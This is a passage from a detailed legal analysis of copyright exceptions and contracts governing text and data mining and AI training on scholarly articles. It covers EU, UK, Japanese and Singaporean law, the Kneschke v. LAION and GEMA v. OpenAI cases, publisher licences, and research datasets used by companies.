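Publishers cannot remove these rights by contract, because Article 7 makes any term that conflicts with Article 3 unenforceable. The directive does not allow researchers to break paywalls or other technical locks, but publishers must give them the means to use the exception, and member states must step in if publishers do not. *Articles 3-4*, a guide by White and Bogataj Jančič from the library association LIBER and the public-domain group Communia, oversimplifies the position by describing technical measures as unable to prevent research mining. Publishers may also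 protect the security and stability of their systems, so they could slow down a download of ten thousand articles but not refuse it permanently.

### Article 4: everyone else, unless the rights holder objects

Article 4 allows anyone with lawful access, including companies, to mine for any purpose. They may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires, and the exception does not apply if the rights holder has expressly reserved the right to mine. For content that is publicly available online, the reservation should be machine-readable. A reservation has no effect on research organisations mining under Article 3. Article 7 does not protect the Article 4 exception from contract terms, so a subscription agreement can forbid a company to mine.

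It is unclear whether a reservation on one website covers copies of the same work elsewhere. Suppose the publisher of the alloy paper reserves its rights on its own website, while a university repository hosts the accepted manuscript with no reservation. Article 4 refers to rights holders reserving the use of "works", which suggests that the publisher's reservation covers every copy of the text it owns. But the usual tool, the robots.txt file, applies to only one website, so a crawler that visits the repository will not find the reservation. A company that wants to be safe should check the publisher's site as well.

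*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief that Meta paid for, calls the opt-out a balanced approach but argues that it works only if everyone can tell when a reservation is valid. It also suggests that authors lose less than they fear, because copyright still applies to what a model produces. That gives songwriters some protection, but a model trained on a scientific paper will rarely reproduce the paper's wording, so most bargaining over research literature happens before training or not at all.

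### Kneschke v. LAION

In the leading case on the two exceptions, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, the German nonprofit behind the image dataset LAION-5B, over one photograph. *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a court press release republished by the picture-industry association CEPIC, sets out the facts. LAION began with an American dataset of image addresses and descriptions. In the second half of 2021 it downloaded the images, used software to compare each one with its description and dropped the pairs that did not match well enough. It then published the addresses and descriptions of the remaining 5.85 billion pairs, but not the images. One of the images it downloaded was a preview of Kneschke's photograph from a stock agency's website, whose terms banned access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like".

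The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024 (Hembt, Lutzhöft and Bond, *Long-awaited German judgment by the District Court of Hamburg (Kneschke v. LAION)*). The court relied on section 60d of the German Copyright Act, which implements Article 3. It held that building a dataset counted as research even though the dataset was only a basis for later discoveries. Kneschke pointed to LAION's links with AI companies, but he had not shown that any company both controlled LAION and got its results on better terms. The court also remarked, though it did not need to decide the point, that a ban written in ordinary English might be machine-readable now that AI can understand it.

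The Hamburg Higher Regional Court rejected Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025 and went further, holding that both exceptions protected LAION. Under section 44b, the German version of Article 4, checking whether a picture matches its caption counted as mining because it is an analysis that yields information, so the court did not need to decide whether training a model on the dataset would also be mining. Taylor Wessing's *AI & Copyright Case Tracker* summarises the ruling as extending the exceptions to model training, which seems broader than what the court decided.

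The agency's ban did not help Kneschke because he had not shown that software could read a reservation in natural language when LAION made the download in 2021. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* notes that the ban appeared in the website's source code as well as in its terms, so it was not enough that a machine could find the text. The court considered the technology of the time, so the same argument would be much harder to make for a company that downloads papers in 2026, perhaps with a language model that could summarise the publisher's terms.

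The court treated the making of the dataset as applied research because it was a methodical, verifiable process aimed at future knowledge. The research exception applied even though commercial developers could use the dataset, since it was released openly to everyone. The exception protects only LAION's own copying, not later downloads by people who use its links.

heise online's *AI Training* reports that the appeal court allowed a further appeal because no higher court had yet ruled on copyright and AI training. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, heard the case on 3 September 2026. According to AFP's *Datensatz für KI-Training* (2026), the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction and left open whether an exception justified it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that mining means evaluating large quantities of data, whereas LAION's software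 compared one picture with one caption at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of mining. Section 44b of the German statute favours LAION on this point, since it defines mining as the automated analysis of "one or more" works.

The court plans to announce its decision on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). The decision may not end the case, because the court must send any open question about the directive to the EU's Court of Justice, as Koch explained at the hearing. Soon afterwards, Preiss (2026) reported in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* that the court was poised to do so.

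The LAION case is a close guide for people who build datasets from papers, because text projects often take the same steps. Someone who downloads a million papers, uses software to check that each abstract belongs to its paper, and publishes only the links has done almost exactly what LAION did.

### Training and memorised text

A court can decide Kneschke's case without ruling on whether the training itself is text and data mining. The Munich Regional Court had to answer that question in *GEMA v OpenAI*, which concerned song lyrics. It refused to apply section 44b to the training because the copies made there do more than prepare for an analysis (LG München I, 2025).

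In deciding whether memorised text is a reproduction, the court applied the German definition, which requires that the work be fixed in a physical form from which people can perceive it, even indirectly. It held that a model that outputs the lyrics on request meets both conditions. Even if no identifiable record inside the model holds a given song, the court held, the song is still fixed if the parameters it was broken up into are in the model. A compressed file is similar, because nobody can read a song in its bytes either.

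Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, argues that training encodes statistical patterns and does not fix protected expression, and that Article 4 would allow it anyway if nobody had opted out. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025), by contrast, concludes that training may involve reproduction. Bonadio's argument is convincing for most of what a model learns, but it is hard to reconcile with models that output lyrics almost word for word. Freshfields' *AI Training & Copyright Part 2* reports criticism that the Munich court took a shortcut in holding OpenAI liable.

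The EU's Court of Justice may settle some of this in *Like Company v Google*, the Hungarian publisher's case over the Gemini chatbot. The Court's Grand Chamber, which hears its most important cases, held the hearing on 10 March 2026, according to Hengeler Mueller, Google's law firm. On 3 November, Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the questions about training. His opinion is not binding, but the Court could follow it and leave those questions for a later case, which might well be Kneschke's. The judges have begun deliberating but have not set a date for the judgment.

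If the judges do rule on training and agree with him that the mining exception generally covers it, the Munich court's narrower reading will no longer stand, because national courts must follow the Court of Justice on EU law. The memorisation ruling could still stand, because Article 4 allows copies only for mining, and a model that recites a song to its users does not seem to be mining it.

Szpunar is more generous than the Hamburg court towards authors who opt out. As Cornelißen summarises the opinion, a robots.txt file counts as a reservation, and so does Google-Extended, Google's setting for websites that do not want their pages used to train Gemini. A sentence in a website's terms may also be enough if current crawlers can reliably understand it. A publisher that bans mining in its terms would prefer this test to the Hamburg one, although the two are compatible if they differ only because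 one considers crawlers in 2021 and the other crawlers in 2026.

Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects to the opinion's economics. He counts 34 assumptions about markets, 18 of them unsourced, and says no competition authority has confirmed the central one, that publishers can bargain with Google. The objection matters for opt-outs in general, because a small scholarly society that blocks Google's crawlers to get paid for training may lose readers without being paid.

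Most of the opinion concerns Gemini's answers. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), an answer based on a retrieved article may infringe the publisher's reproduction right if the chatbot obtained the article unlawfully, for example by bypassing a paywall, or if the answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. Reporting the facts in new words is allowed. Journal publishers lack the press publishers' right, but they could make a similar argument from ordinary copyright against an AI research assistant that retells a discussion section sentence by sentence.

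### The AI Act's copyright policy

If a developer ignores an author's reservation, the author has to discover this and then sue. The EU's AI Act adds regulatory duties. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting reservations made under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive. Article 53(1)(d) requires them to publish a summary of their training data.

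The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Models released under an open-source licence are not exempt. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, whose signatories agree to obey robots.txt, not to bypass paywalls, and to avoid sites that authorities in the EU have recognised as persistent infringers.

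Kochetkov writes that providers must comply wherever they trained the model. That view rests on a recital, which helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty by itself. A developer that trained in California under fair use could argue that no EU reservation applied to copying there. But it would be arguing with the regulator that controls its access to the European market, so many providers will probably respect the reservations anyway.

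A university that publishes a dataset is not a model provider, so it needs no such policy. The duty still affects it indirectly, because a provider that wants to train on the dataset has to know whether any of the papers carried a reservation when they were downloaded. That information is easy to record during download but nearly impossible to reconstruct years later.

From December 2025 to January 2026, the Commission consulted on which machine-readable protocols providers should recognise. It was due to report on the directive by June 2026. According to Preiss, it was still considering in September whether the rules need revision.

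### The United Kingdom

Section 29A of the UK Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, in force since 2014, is the narrowest of these exceptions. Someone with lawful access to a work may copy it for computational analysis if the sole purpose is non-commercial research. The copy must acknowledge the source where practicable. Passing the copy to another person without the owner's permission, or using it for any other purpose, infringes copyright. But contract terms that prohibit the analysis are unenforceable, and copyright owners cannot opt out.

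Section 29A covers only non-commercial research, whoever carries it out. A university professor who mines papers to help a drug company choose a product is therefore not covered. Copies made for a non-commercial study also cannot be used later by a start-up.

The UK has had one major trial on AI training, and it did not settle whether training infringes copyright. Getty Images dropped that part of its case against Stability AI because it had no evidence that Stable Diffusion was trained in the UK. It pursued the claim that distributing the model in the UK was dealing in an infringing copy, but lost because the High Court ruled that the weights store no copies. Unless Getty succeeds on appeal, a developer can train a model abroad, under a more permissive law, and offer it in the UK.

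The government has tried to replace this arrangement. Kochetkov lists the four options it was considering in December 2025: do nothing, require licences in every case, allow mining broadly, or allow it unless the rights holder objects. The government preferred the last, which resembles the EU's rule. Of more than 11,500 responses to its consultation, 88 per cent backed requiring licences in every case and 3 per cent backed the government's preference. Kochetkov interprets these figures as a public mandate, but most people who respond to a copyright consultation are rights holders. In its March 2026 report, the government gave up its preference without adopting another option. Section 29A does not seem to have changed since.

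### Japan and Singapore

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, in force since 2019, allows anyone, including a company, to use a work as far as necessary if the purpose is neither to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses nor to let others enjoy them. The article gives data analysis as an example. A chemist who reads a paper enjoys it in this sense, while a program that extracts melting points from it does not. Rights holders cannot opt out, and the article does not require lawful access.

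Japan's exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner, given the kind of work and how it is used. In 2024, Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs published guidance on AI, which does not bind courts. It gives the example of copying a database that the owner sells for data analysis. This matters for research literature because several publishers sell access to their articles in a form made for mining. Under the guidance, a developer who trains a model in order to reproduce works in its training data has a purpose of enjoyment, and much the same applies to an assistant that retrieves texts and displays their expression.

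Singapore's Copyright Act 2021, like Japan's law, allows commercial use, but it sets firmer conditions. Section 244 lets anyone copy works for computational data analysis, which the Act defines to include using works as examples to improve a computer program. The Act gives training software to recognise images as an example, so the German dispute over whether the exception covers AI training hardly arises. Rights holders cannot opt out or forbid the analysis by contract.

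The user must have lawful access to the work, which excludes anyone who gets round a paywall. The exception also does not cover copies from a site that flagrantly infringes copyright, unless the user did not know and could not reasonably have known that it did so. The user may not supply the copies to anyone else, except to verify the results or for joint research on the same subject.

| Exception | Who may mine | Opt-out | Contract that forbids mining | Main limit |
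|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 3 | Research organisations and cultural institutions | No | Unenforceable | Scientific research only |
| EU, Article 4 | Anyone | Yes | Binding | Ends where the rights holder objects |
| UK, section 29A | Anyone | No | Unenforceable | Non-commercial research only |
| Japan, article 30-4 | Anyone | No | Unsettled | No unreasonable harm to the owner |
| Singapore, section 244 | Anyone | No | Unenforceable | Lawful access |

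### Countries that declined or are still drafting

Australia has no mining exception, and its attorney-general ruled one out in October 2025. In India, a government committee proposed in December 2025 that developers be allowed to train on any work they can lawfully access, but be required to pay royalties to a central body. Unlike the EU's approach, this would give authors payment instead of the power to refuse.

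Hong Kong's government said in 2025 that it would draft an exception covering commercial mining, with an opt-out. Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 that would let research and cultural institutions mine works for free but require commercial developers to pay. In countries with neither an exception nor a fair use rule, a developer needs a licence for almost everything still under copyright.

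### Ten thousand paywalled articles in three countries

Suppose a university and a battery manufacturer subscribe to the same journals. Each wants to download 10,000 articles on battery chemistry and use software to extract the materials tested and the capacities measured. Both subscription contracts forbid text mining, and the publisher's website has a machine-readable reservation of rights.

In Germany the university can go ahead. Its subscription gives it lawful access, the reservation has no effect on research under section 60d, and the publisher cannot rely on the contract. The university may share the copies with a defined group of colleagues for joint research, but it must end their access when the research is over. It may keep its own copies securely for as long as they are needed for the research or for checking its results, but it may not post the articles.

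The manufacturer has to rely on section 44b, but the publisher's reservation defeats that exception. German law requires a machine-readable reservation for works "accessible online", while the directive asks for one where content is publicly available online, and an article behind a paywall is arguably not public. If the publisher had written its objection only in the subscription agreement, a court would have to decide whether that was a valid reservation. The decision would affect the copyright claim, but the manufacturer would have broken its contract either way.

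The British university is nearly as well placed, because Section 29A overrides the contract as long as the project is non-commercial throughout. If a colleague at another university wants to repeat the analysis, the safe course is to download the articles through her own library, since the exception does not allow the first university to send them. The British manufacturer has no exception for a commercial project, whether or not the rightsholder has reserved its rights, and must buy permission.

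In Japan, article 30-4 treats the university and the manufacturer alike. Neither reads the articles for their own sake, and the publisher's reservation of rights has no legal force. But if the publisher sells a mining service for these journals, downloading the articles one by one to avoid paying for it could count as unreasonable harm. That argument is stronger against the manufacturer, which is a likely customer for the service. The contract is a separate risk for both, because article 30-4 does not mention contracts and lawyers disagree about whether a contractual ban on mining is enforceable despite it.

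The answers become less certain if either of them wants to train a language model on the articles. In Germany the university's position would depend on whether training counts as mining, and the Munich court and Szpunar disagree about that. British courts have not decided whether "computational analysis" includes training. The Japanese exception fits training well as long as nobody intends the model to reproduce the articles.

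If a manufacturer with offices in all three countries did the work in Japan, the downloads would fall under Japanese copyright law, but a worldwide subscription agreement would still bind the company. Copying the files to a server in Munich or London would be a new reproduction under German or British law. The extracted table of materials and capacities is only a list of facts, so copyright does not stop the company from sending it to any of its offices.

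## Publisher contracts and licences sold for AI training

An American university that subscribes to the same battery journals has less legal protection than the German or British one. Fair use may well cover mining the ten thousand articles, but a researcher who does so when the subscription agreement forbids it breaks the contract. EU and British law make such terms unenforceable against research users, but the United States has no similar statute. Librarians call it contract override when a private agreement forbids what a copyright exception would allow.

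A publisher that sues only for breach of contract cannot claim copyright's statutory damages, but it can cut off access, which is quicker than suing. Publishers normally sell access to a whole university, so if one researcher downloads papers with a script, her colleagues could lose access to their journals too.

### The University of California's case against AI clauses

The University of California spends more than $60 million a year on electronic content for its campuses. In *Fair use rights to conduct text and data mining*, Samberg, Vollmer and Teremi (2024) explain why its librarians object to contracts that override fair use. They write that publishers increasingly present agreements that ban AI training or charge extra for it, so the university pays for something Congress has already allowed. When a library can't afford the fee, the vendor may offer similar terms directly to a research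 team, sometimes for hundreds of thousands of dollars. The librarians add that publishers already have to accept research mining in the EU and could do the same in the United States. SPARC (2024) reported that attempts to restrict AI appeared widespread in the United States and Canada, and that some publishers had tried to add the terms mid-contract, which libraries had successfully refused.

In *Restricting Innovation*, Samberg and Hansen (2024) criticise a clause that a commercial publisher proposed. It would have barred the university from using the articles to train any AI tool that outsiders could use, and from training anyone else's tool on them at all. In 2017 chemists trained a tool on 12,000 papers about making metal oxides, so that it could predict what given reaction conditions would produce. Under the clause they could not have shared it. In 2023 another group trained Chemical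 Data Extractor, an open-source program, to recognise a class of porous materials in papers. The clause would have forbidden this training because others had written the program.

Publishers mainly worry that researchers might leak paywalled articles and that someone might use AI to build a substitute for the journals. The UC librarians accept both worries as understandable. Rosenberger reports in *UNC Libraries still negotiating with publishers over AI contract language* that Elsevier, in talks with the University of North Carolina (UNC), had no objection to generative AI in a closed environment as long as the articles were not used to train a third party's model. It also disliked the idea of models that mix peer-reviewed research with less reliable sources. STM (2026), the trade association of scientific publishers, argues that research tools will be more trustworthy if their builders cooperate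 with publishers on licensing.

The librarians answer that existing contracts already forbid leaks and competing products, so a ban on AI would add no protection and would harm research. They overestimate those contracts a little. A UNC librarian told Rosenberger that the library cannot monitor what happens to an article after someone takes it from a database. But such a library couldn't enforce a ban on AI either, so the new clause would mostly restrain researchers who read and obey their contracts.

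Publishers could also argue, correctly under the law, that fair use permits copying but does not require anyone to supply a copy, and that a library may refuse terms it dislikes. In practice, though, a library cannot buy the same article from a competitor, and UNC was reluctant to give up Elsevier's journals.

### What UC and Elsevier agreed

The University of California (UC) has more bargaining power than most universities because it produces over 8 per cent of American scholarly publishing. It used that power to obtain the *Fifth Amendment to Elsevier Subscription Agreement* (2025), which lets its researchers build their own AI tools on Elsevier's articles and use other people's non-generative tools, as long as they do not redistribute the articles or create a competing or commercial product for third parties. A UC group could therefore train Chemical Data Extractor on Elsevier papers and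 probably share the result free of charge.

The terms for other companies' generative AI are stricter. Researchers may use such a tool only in a closed environment, and may train it on the articles only if UC has signed a licence that keeps the trained tool inside the university. Under such a licence, a group could fine-tune an open-weight language model on battery papers and use it on campus, but could not release the weights.

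Elsevier and UC also agreed to renegotiate "in good faith" if a US court decided that fair use of AI tools was broader than these limits. Judges Alsup and Chhabria arguably did so within three months, when they found that training commercial language models was fair use. The University of California's *Seventh Amendment to Elsevier Subscription Agreement* (2025), signed that December, extended the deal to the end of 2027 without changing the AI terms. The clause only requires the parties to negotiate, and Elsevier could argue that rulings about models trained on novels don't apply to research papers.

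According to UCOLASC (2026), the faculty committee that oversees UC's library policy, UC had acceptable terms with Elsevier and Springer Nature by February 2026, but other publishers, including scholarly societies, still wanted restrictions or extra fees. UCOLASC's *Minutes of Meeting* (2026) from May record that AI and mining rights were the point of contention in UC's 2026 contract with one of these publishers, the American Chemical Society, and that 119 faculty members had signed a letter about them. The society kept its journals open to UC during the talks.

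UC publishes these contracts with the prices blacked out, so other universities can copy the wording. This is unusual enough that ARL (2026), which represents 125 research libraries, asked its members in October to renew their commitment to transparency, particularly about AI terms. A small college is unlikely to get the same terms as UC if it cannot see them.

### Mining terms at Elsevier, Springer Nature and Wiley

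The large publishers permit mining within limits set by each one's policy or contract. The *Elsevier Text and Data Mining (TDM) License* gives each researcher a personal key to its API, an interface through which software requests articles directly. *Text and data mining at Springer Nature* also allows ordinary downloads from the publisher's websites. Wiley's terms appear in its *Enhanced Access Master Agreement* (2026) for the French university consortium Couperin.

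| | Elsevier | Springer Nature | Wiley, French contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may mine paywalled articles | Researchers at subscribing institutions | Researchers at subscribing academic institutions | Users at the subscribing institution |
| Interface | API only | Websites, at one request per second, or an API at extra cost | An API that Wiley approves |
| Purpose | "non-commercial research purposes" | "non-commercial research" | "non-commercial, scholarly research related to specific projects" |
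| Wording that results may include | Snippets of up to 200 characters | Extracts, but no duplicated full text | Brief quotations |
| Companies | Must ask their account manager | Pay a fee | Need Wiley's written consent |

Downloading ten thousand battery articles from Springer Nature's websites at the permitted rate would take just under three hours. Downloading them through its API, which allows 150 requests a minute, would take a little over one hour. Elsevier supplies XML, according to its page *Text and data mining*. XML keeps a paper's structure and is easier to process than the PDFs that American users of Moen's tutorial, *Wiley Text and Data Mining (TDM) in Python*, get from Wiley's API.

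Elsevier's limit of 200 characters is about thirty words, enough for the sentence that reports a melting point but not the paragraph that explains it. Elsevier also requires published results to carry a notice permitting only non-commercial reuse. A researcher who mines a table of melting points under these terms must attach the notice, even though copyright does not protect the numbers. Someone who later downloads the table has not agreed to Elsevier's terms, so the notice probably does not restrict that person's use of the numbers.

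Permission to mine does not necessarily include permission to train. Springer Nature says in its *AI guidance for our communities and partners* that "AI training and third-party access are not allowed unless explicitly licensed" for academic customers. UC has such a licence, but a university on standard terms may not have one. For the public, the *TDM Reservation policy* on Springer Nature's developer site reserves both mining under Article 4 of the EU directive and any use for developing AI. It exempts open-access articles, whose own licences apply. Springer Nature's *Additional terms for API users* place the abstract of a paywalled article under the same restrictions as its full text, so taking abstracts in bulk from this API has no advantage over taking them from Crossref or arXiv.

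The French contract with Wiley differs from American ones because the customer also has mining rights under EU law. The contract forbids using the articles with a third party's generative AI tool, and it counts company-funded research as commercial, except for doctoral theses. The EU's research exception has neither limit. Wiley states that the agreement is not meant to restrict statutory mining rights, so a French university can mine for research on the law's terms where the contract's are narrower. The university pays no extra fee for non-commercial mining.

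European companies have no such protection. Wyber (2026), in *Apply AI?*, written for the library campaign Knowledge Rights 21, complains that even when firms and researchers have lawful access to material, they may need another licence or have to pay again to use AI on it, or a contract may forbid that use.

### When a website's terms bind a scraper

Unlike subscription agreements, most website terms are unsigned. *AI Is Reigniting Decades-Old Questions Over Digital Rights*, in Tech Policy Press, describes how some publishers try to restrict AI through terms that nobody negotiates. Under ordinary contract law, whether those terms bind a person who scrapes the site depends on whether that person had notice of them and did something that showed agreement.

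Clicking "I agree" when opening an account normally satisfies both requirements. A link at the foot of the page often satisfies neither. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a shopper to terms linked from every page of the bookseller's site, because nothing prompted him to read them. It is harder for scrapers to claim they didn't know the terms if they return repeatedly. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), Verio's software queried a database of domain names every day, and each answer came with the conditions of use. The Second Circuit held that Verio knew the conditions and accepted them by continuing. An AI developer who has received a letter from a publisher about its terms is in much the same position.

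The wording of a site's terms also matters. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (January 2024), a federal judge in California held that Meta's terms did not prohibit a data-selling company from collecting public pages while logged out, even though the company had accounts. Many journal sites have terms that cover every visitor, with or without an account, and a court could read those more strictly.

Under a doctrine called preemption, federal copyright law can override even a valid contract. Section 301 of the Copyright Act displaces state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, and courts also refuse to enforce state law that obstructs what Congress intended. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (May 2024), the social network X sued the same data company for scraping and selling its users' public posts in breach of its terms. Judge Alsup, who later decided *Bartz*, dismissed the suit. X's users keep the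 copyright in their posts and give X only a non-exclusive licence. Alsup reasoned that enforcing the terms would let X run its own private copyright system and charge for copying that the copyright owners had not forbidden or that fair use allowed. In November 2024 he let X try again with claims that the scraping had impaired its servers, but not with claims about copying and selling the data.

A service that hosts other people's papers under non-exclusive licences is in a similar position to X in *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, so its terms are a weak basis for stopping a builder from copying the papers. Elsevier owns or exclusively controls most of its paywalled articles, so it can sue for infringement, and the builder can plead fair use. If Elsevier sued under its website terms instead, the builder could rely on half of Judge Alsup's reasoning in the X case, that a ban on fair copying gives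 the publisher more rights than Congress did.

Other courts would be less willing to find preemption. The appeals court in *ProCD* enforced the ban on commercial use of telephone listings, reasoning that a contract binds only the people who accept it while copyright binds everyone, so the two are not equivalent. The Second Circuit was more willing to find preemption in the case about song lyrics. A trial judge's decision such as Alsup's binds neither court. The preemption argument is weakest against a subscription agreement that a university's lawyers negotiated line by line, which is why UC's librarians worked on the wording instead of suing.

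### Deals between publishers and AI companies

Publishers restrict customers but also sell training rights. In May 2024 it emerged that Microsoft would pay Informa, the parent company of Taylor & Francis, an initial $10 million and further sums through 2027. By July Informa expected more than $75 million from such licensing that year. Wiley made agreements, reportedly worth $45 million, with two large technology companies it did not name. Pooley collects these figures from company filings and the trade press in *Large Language Publishing*, and reports that neither publisher told its authors beforehand.

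A direct deal like Microsoft's can include the files, which may be worth as much to a developer as permission to use them. Sag argues that buyers also pay for access and to avoid lawsuits, so the sums are weak evidence of whether American law requires a licence.

Springer Nature says it licenses content for large language models only in limited cases, because a model cannot credit every source it was trained on. Its other AI licences allow short summaries with attribution and prohibit verbatim distribution.

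Pooley objects that publishers are selling something they did not pay to produce. Newspapers can cite reporters' salaries when they ask AI companies for money, but academics write and review for publishers without pay, often supported by public funds. Publishers do pay for editing, typesetting and hosting, and a developer who wants a hundred thousand clean XML files is buying some of that work. Those costs are a less convincing justification for keeping all the income.

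### Collective licences

A startup that wants papers from two hundred publishers can't negotiate with each of them. The Copyright Clearance Center, which sold the photocopying permissions that Texaco did without, now offers a single licence for training. This *AI Systems Training License* covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning and lets the licensee offer the trained system to the public. The center passes the fees on to participating rights holders. The licence covers only their works, so a developer has to look up each title or DOI in the center's database.

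The licence does not supply the papers or authorise scraping them, so the developer must acquire them lawfully. It covers only training. A company that trains a chemistry assistant under it may let the assistant answer from what it has learned, with short summaries and quotations. If the assistant also uses retrieval-augmented generation, the company needs another licence. The center also prohibits answers "in the style of" an author, which goes further than copyright law.

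Its older Annual Copyright License covers retrieval and prompting as well as training, but only inside the licensee's own business. A drug company can therefore run a retrieval assistant for its chemists under the annual licence. Neither licence covers a company that sells such an assistant to outsiders, so that company has to ask the publishers for permission.

Copyright Clearance Center's *CCC expands annual copyright license for higher education* (2026) announced that its annual licence for American universities would cover internal AI use from 1 July 2026. UC's librarians would say that much of this use is fair use even without a licence. A university might still buy the licence for staff who paste whole articles into AI tools, where fair use is less certain than for text and data mining. Whether the licence also lifts an AI ban in a subscription depends on the wording of both contracts.

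The UK's Copyright Licensing Agency announced in April 2025 that it and the societies that collect fees for authors and publishers were developing a collective licence for training generative AI. The licence was intended for cases where a developer could not practically negotiate with each copyright owner. The need for such a licence is clearer in Britain than in the United States, because a company that copies articles in Britain for commercial training has no exception to rely on.

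### What authors are asked and paid

Publishers differ most over whether to ask authors for permission before licensing their work for AI training. Cambridge University Press did ask, and the University of Edinburgh library (2025) praised it and hoped that others would follow. Johns Hopkins University Press gave its book authors a few months in 2025 to opt out and told them to expect less than $100 per title. Taylor & Francis said that authors would receive royalties in line with their contracts. Book contracts usually provide for royalties, but journal agreements almost never do, so journal authors normally receive nothing when a publisher licenses their papers for training.

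Authors and publishers share only some interests. Emily Hudson, a law professor at Oxford, told Times Higher Education (*‘Open season’ on scholars’ rights if Elsevier loses Meta fight*, 2026) that she might happily let researchers train a diagnostic tool on her papers for free, but would be far less comfortable with a technology firm using them for a product that drafts emails. A publisher that sells the same papers to the technology firm and charges the researchers extra does the opposite of what she would prefer.

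Authors who choose an open licence to keep control of their work can still lose control of its commercial use. UCOLASC warns that many commercial publishers take the exclusive commercial rights in articles they publish under CC BY-NC, so only the publisher can license those articles commercially, including by selling them to AI companies.

### Whether an old contract covers AI training

An author who signed a publishing agreement in 1995 could not have had language models in mind, but Samberg and Hansen suspect that publishers may license the work for AI training anyway, because most demand extensive rights in exchange for publication. That is very likely right where the author transferred the whole copyright, since the publisher then owns the rights to every use of the article, including unforeseen ones, and needs no further consent. The publisher also controls legal claims over the article.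 Vivoda, in *Knowledge Vortex*, notes that authors who gave up their copyright may be unable to opt out of a lawsuit that the publisher brings over their articles.

Exclusive licences are harder, because the author keeps whatever the contract does not grant. Springer Nature uses one for its subscription articles and tells authors they retain copyright. American courts have disagreed about whether old grants cover new media. In *Boosey & Hawkes v. Disney* (1998), the Second Circuit held that a 1939 licence to use Stravinsky's music in a motion picture extended to video cassettes. In *Random House v. Rosetta Books* (2001), a New York judge held that the right to publish novels "in book form" did not include e-books. Both courts started from the words of the contract. A grant of "all rights in all media now known or later developed" would probably let a publisher license the work for AI training.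 A grant of the right to publish an article in a particular journal probably would not, and many older agreements fall somewhere in between.

Under German law, a grant of rights for a type of use that is still unknown must be in writing, and the author can generally revoke it until three months after the publisher sends notice of the new use. Whether training counts as a new type of use, and from what date, remains open.

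A publisher cannot license rights it never received, so a developer who buys a licence bears part of the risk that the publisher doesn't hold the training rights. A careful buyer will ask the publisher to guarantee that it holds them and to pay if an author proves otherwise. This guarantee matters more for articles from the 1980s, when some journals collected no signed forms, than for recent papers whose authors accepted the current terms.

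## Research datasets that end up in commercial models

Instead of negotiating with publishers, a company can often download a dataset that a university or nonprofit has already built. The university or nonprofit may have copied the papers lawfully for research, but the company then trains a product on them. The two organizations act separately, under different rules and sometimes in different countries, and an author who objects may find that each holds the other responsible.

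### The Pile and LAION-5B

EleutherAI, then a group of volunteer researchers, released a text dataset called The Pile at the end of 2020. Papers from arXiv and PubMed Central make up more than a sixth of its text. Google and OpenAI donated computing and model access to help the group evaluate the dataset. When EleutherAI became a nonprofit institute in March 2023, its funders included Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion.

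Companies soon began using The Pile. About a quarter of the training text for BloombergGPT, the language model that the financial data company Bloomberg announced in March 2023, came from it. According to Judge Alsup's ruling in *Bartz*, an Anthropic co-founder downloaded Books3, one of The Pile's components, in early 2021, knowing that it consisted of pirated books. A Danish anti-piracy group got Books3 taken off its main host in 2023, but that did not remove the copies companies already had.

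Stability AI, Hugging Face and a company called Doodlebot funded LAION-5B, an image dataset that the nonprofit LAION released in March 2022. Stability AI also donated the computing power that researchers, including a group at the University of Munich, used to train Stable Diffusion on LAION's images. The model came out that August, and Stability AI sold access to it through its own website. In October the company raised $101 million from investors.

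### The data laundering argument

The technologist Andy Baio popularised the phrase "data laundering" in September 2022 with his essay *AI Data Laundering*. His main example was Make-A-Video, a video generator that Meta had just announced. Meta had trained it partly on WebVid-10M, a University of Oxford dataset. The programmer Simon Willison built a tool for browsing WebVid and found that all 10.7 million clips came from Shutterstock, a stock-footage company, with the watermarks still on them. Meta took another 10 million clips from a dataset made by Microsoft Research Asia. Baio argued that outsourcing collection and training to non-commercial bodies "allows corporations to avoid accountability and potential legal liability" (quoted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading*).

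As a legal argument, the complaint runs like this:

1. A research exception, or a fair use defence that rests on research, covers the collector's copying for that research.
2. The company makes copies of its own when it downloads the dataset and trains on it.
3. Those copies serve the company's product, which is a different purpose.
4. The collector's justification therefore does not cover them, and the company needs its own.
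5. If the company paid for the collection, or both sides expected it to use the result, the collecting was commercial too, so the collector's justification also fails.

There is a strong argument that a company needs its own justification for using a research dataset, whoever funded it. In *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* (1996), a federal appeals court ruled against a copy shop that had sold professors' course readings to students. The court judged the shop by its own commercial purpose, not the students' educational one. An AI company has even less claim to rely on a university's purpose, because it isn't copying on the university's behalf.

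A company that trains a commercial model on a research dataset does not necessarily infringe copyright. In the United States it can plead fair use for its own training, as Anthropic and Meta did successfully. In the EU it can rely on the general mining exception if the rights holder has not opted out. Including a paper in a university dataset does not change its copyright, so the laundering metaphor is misleading.

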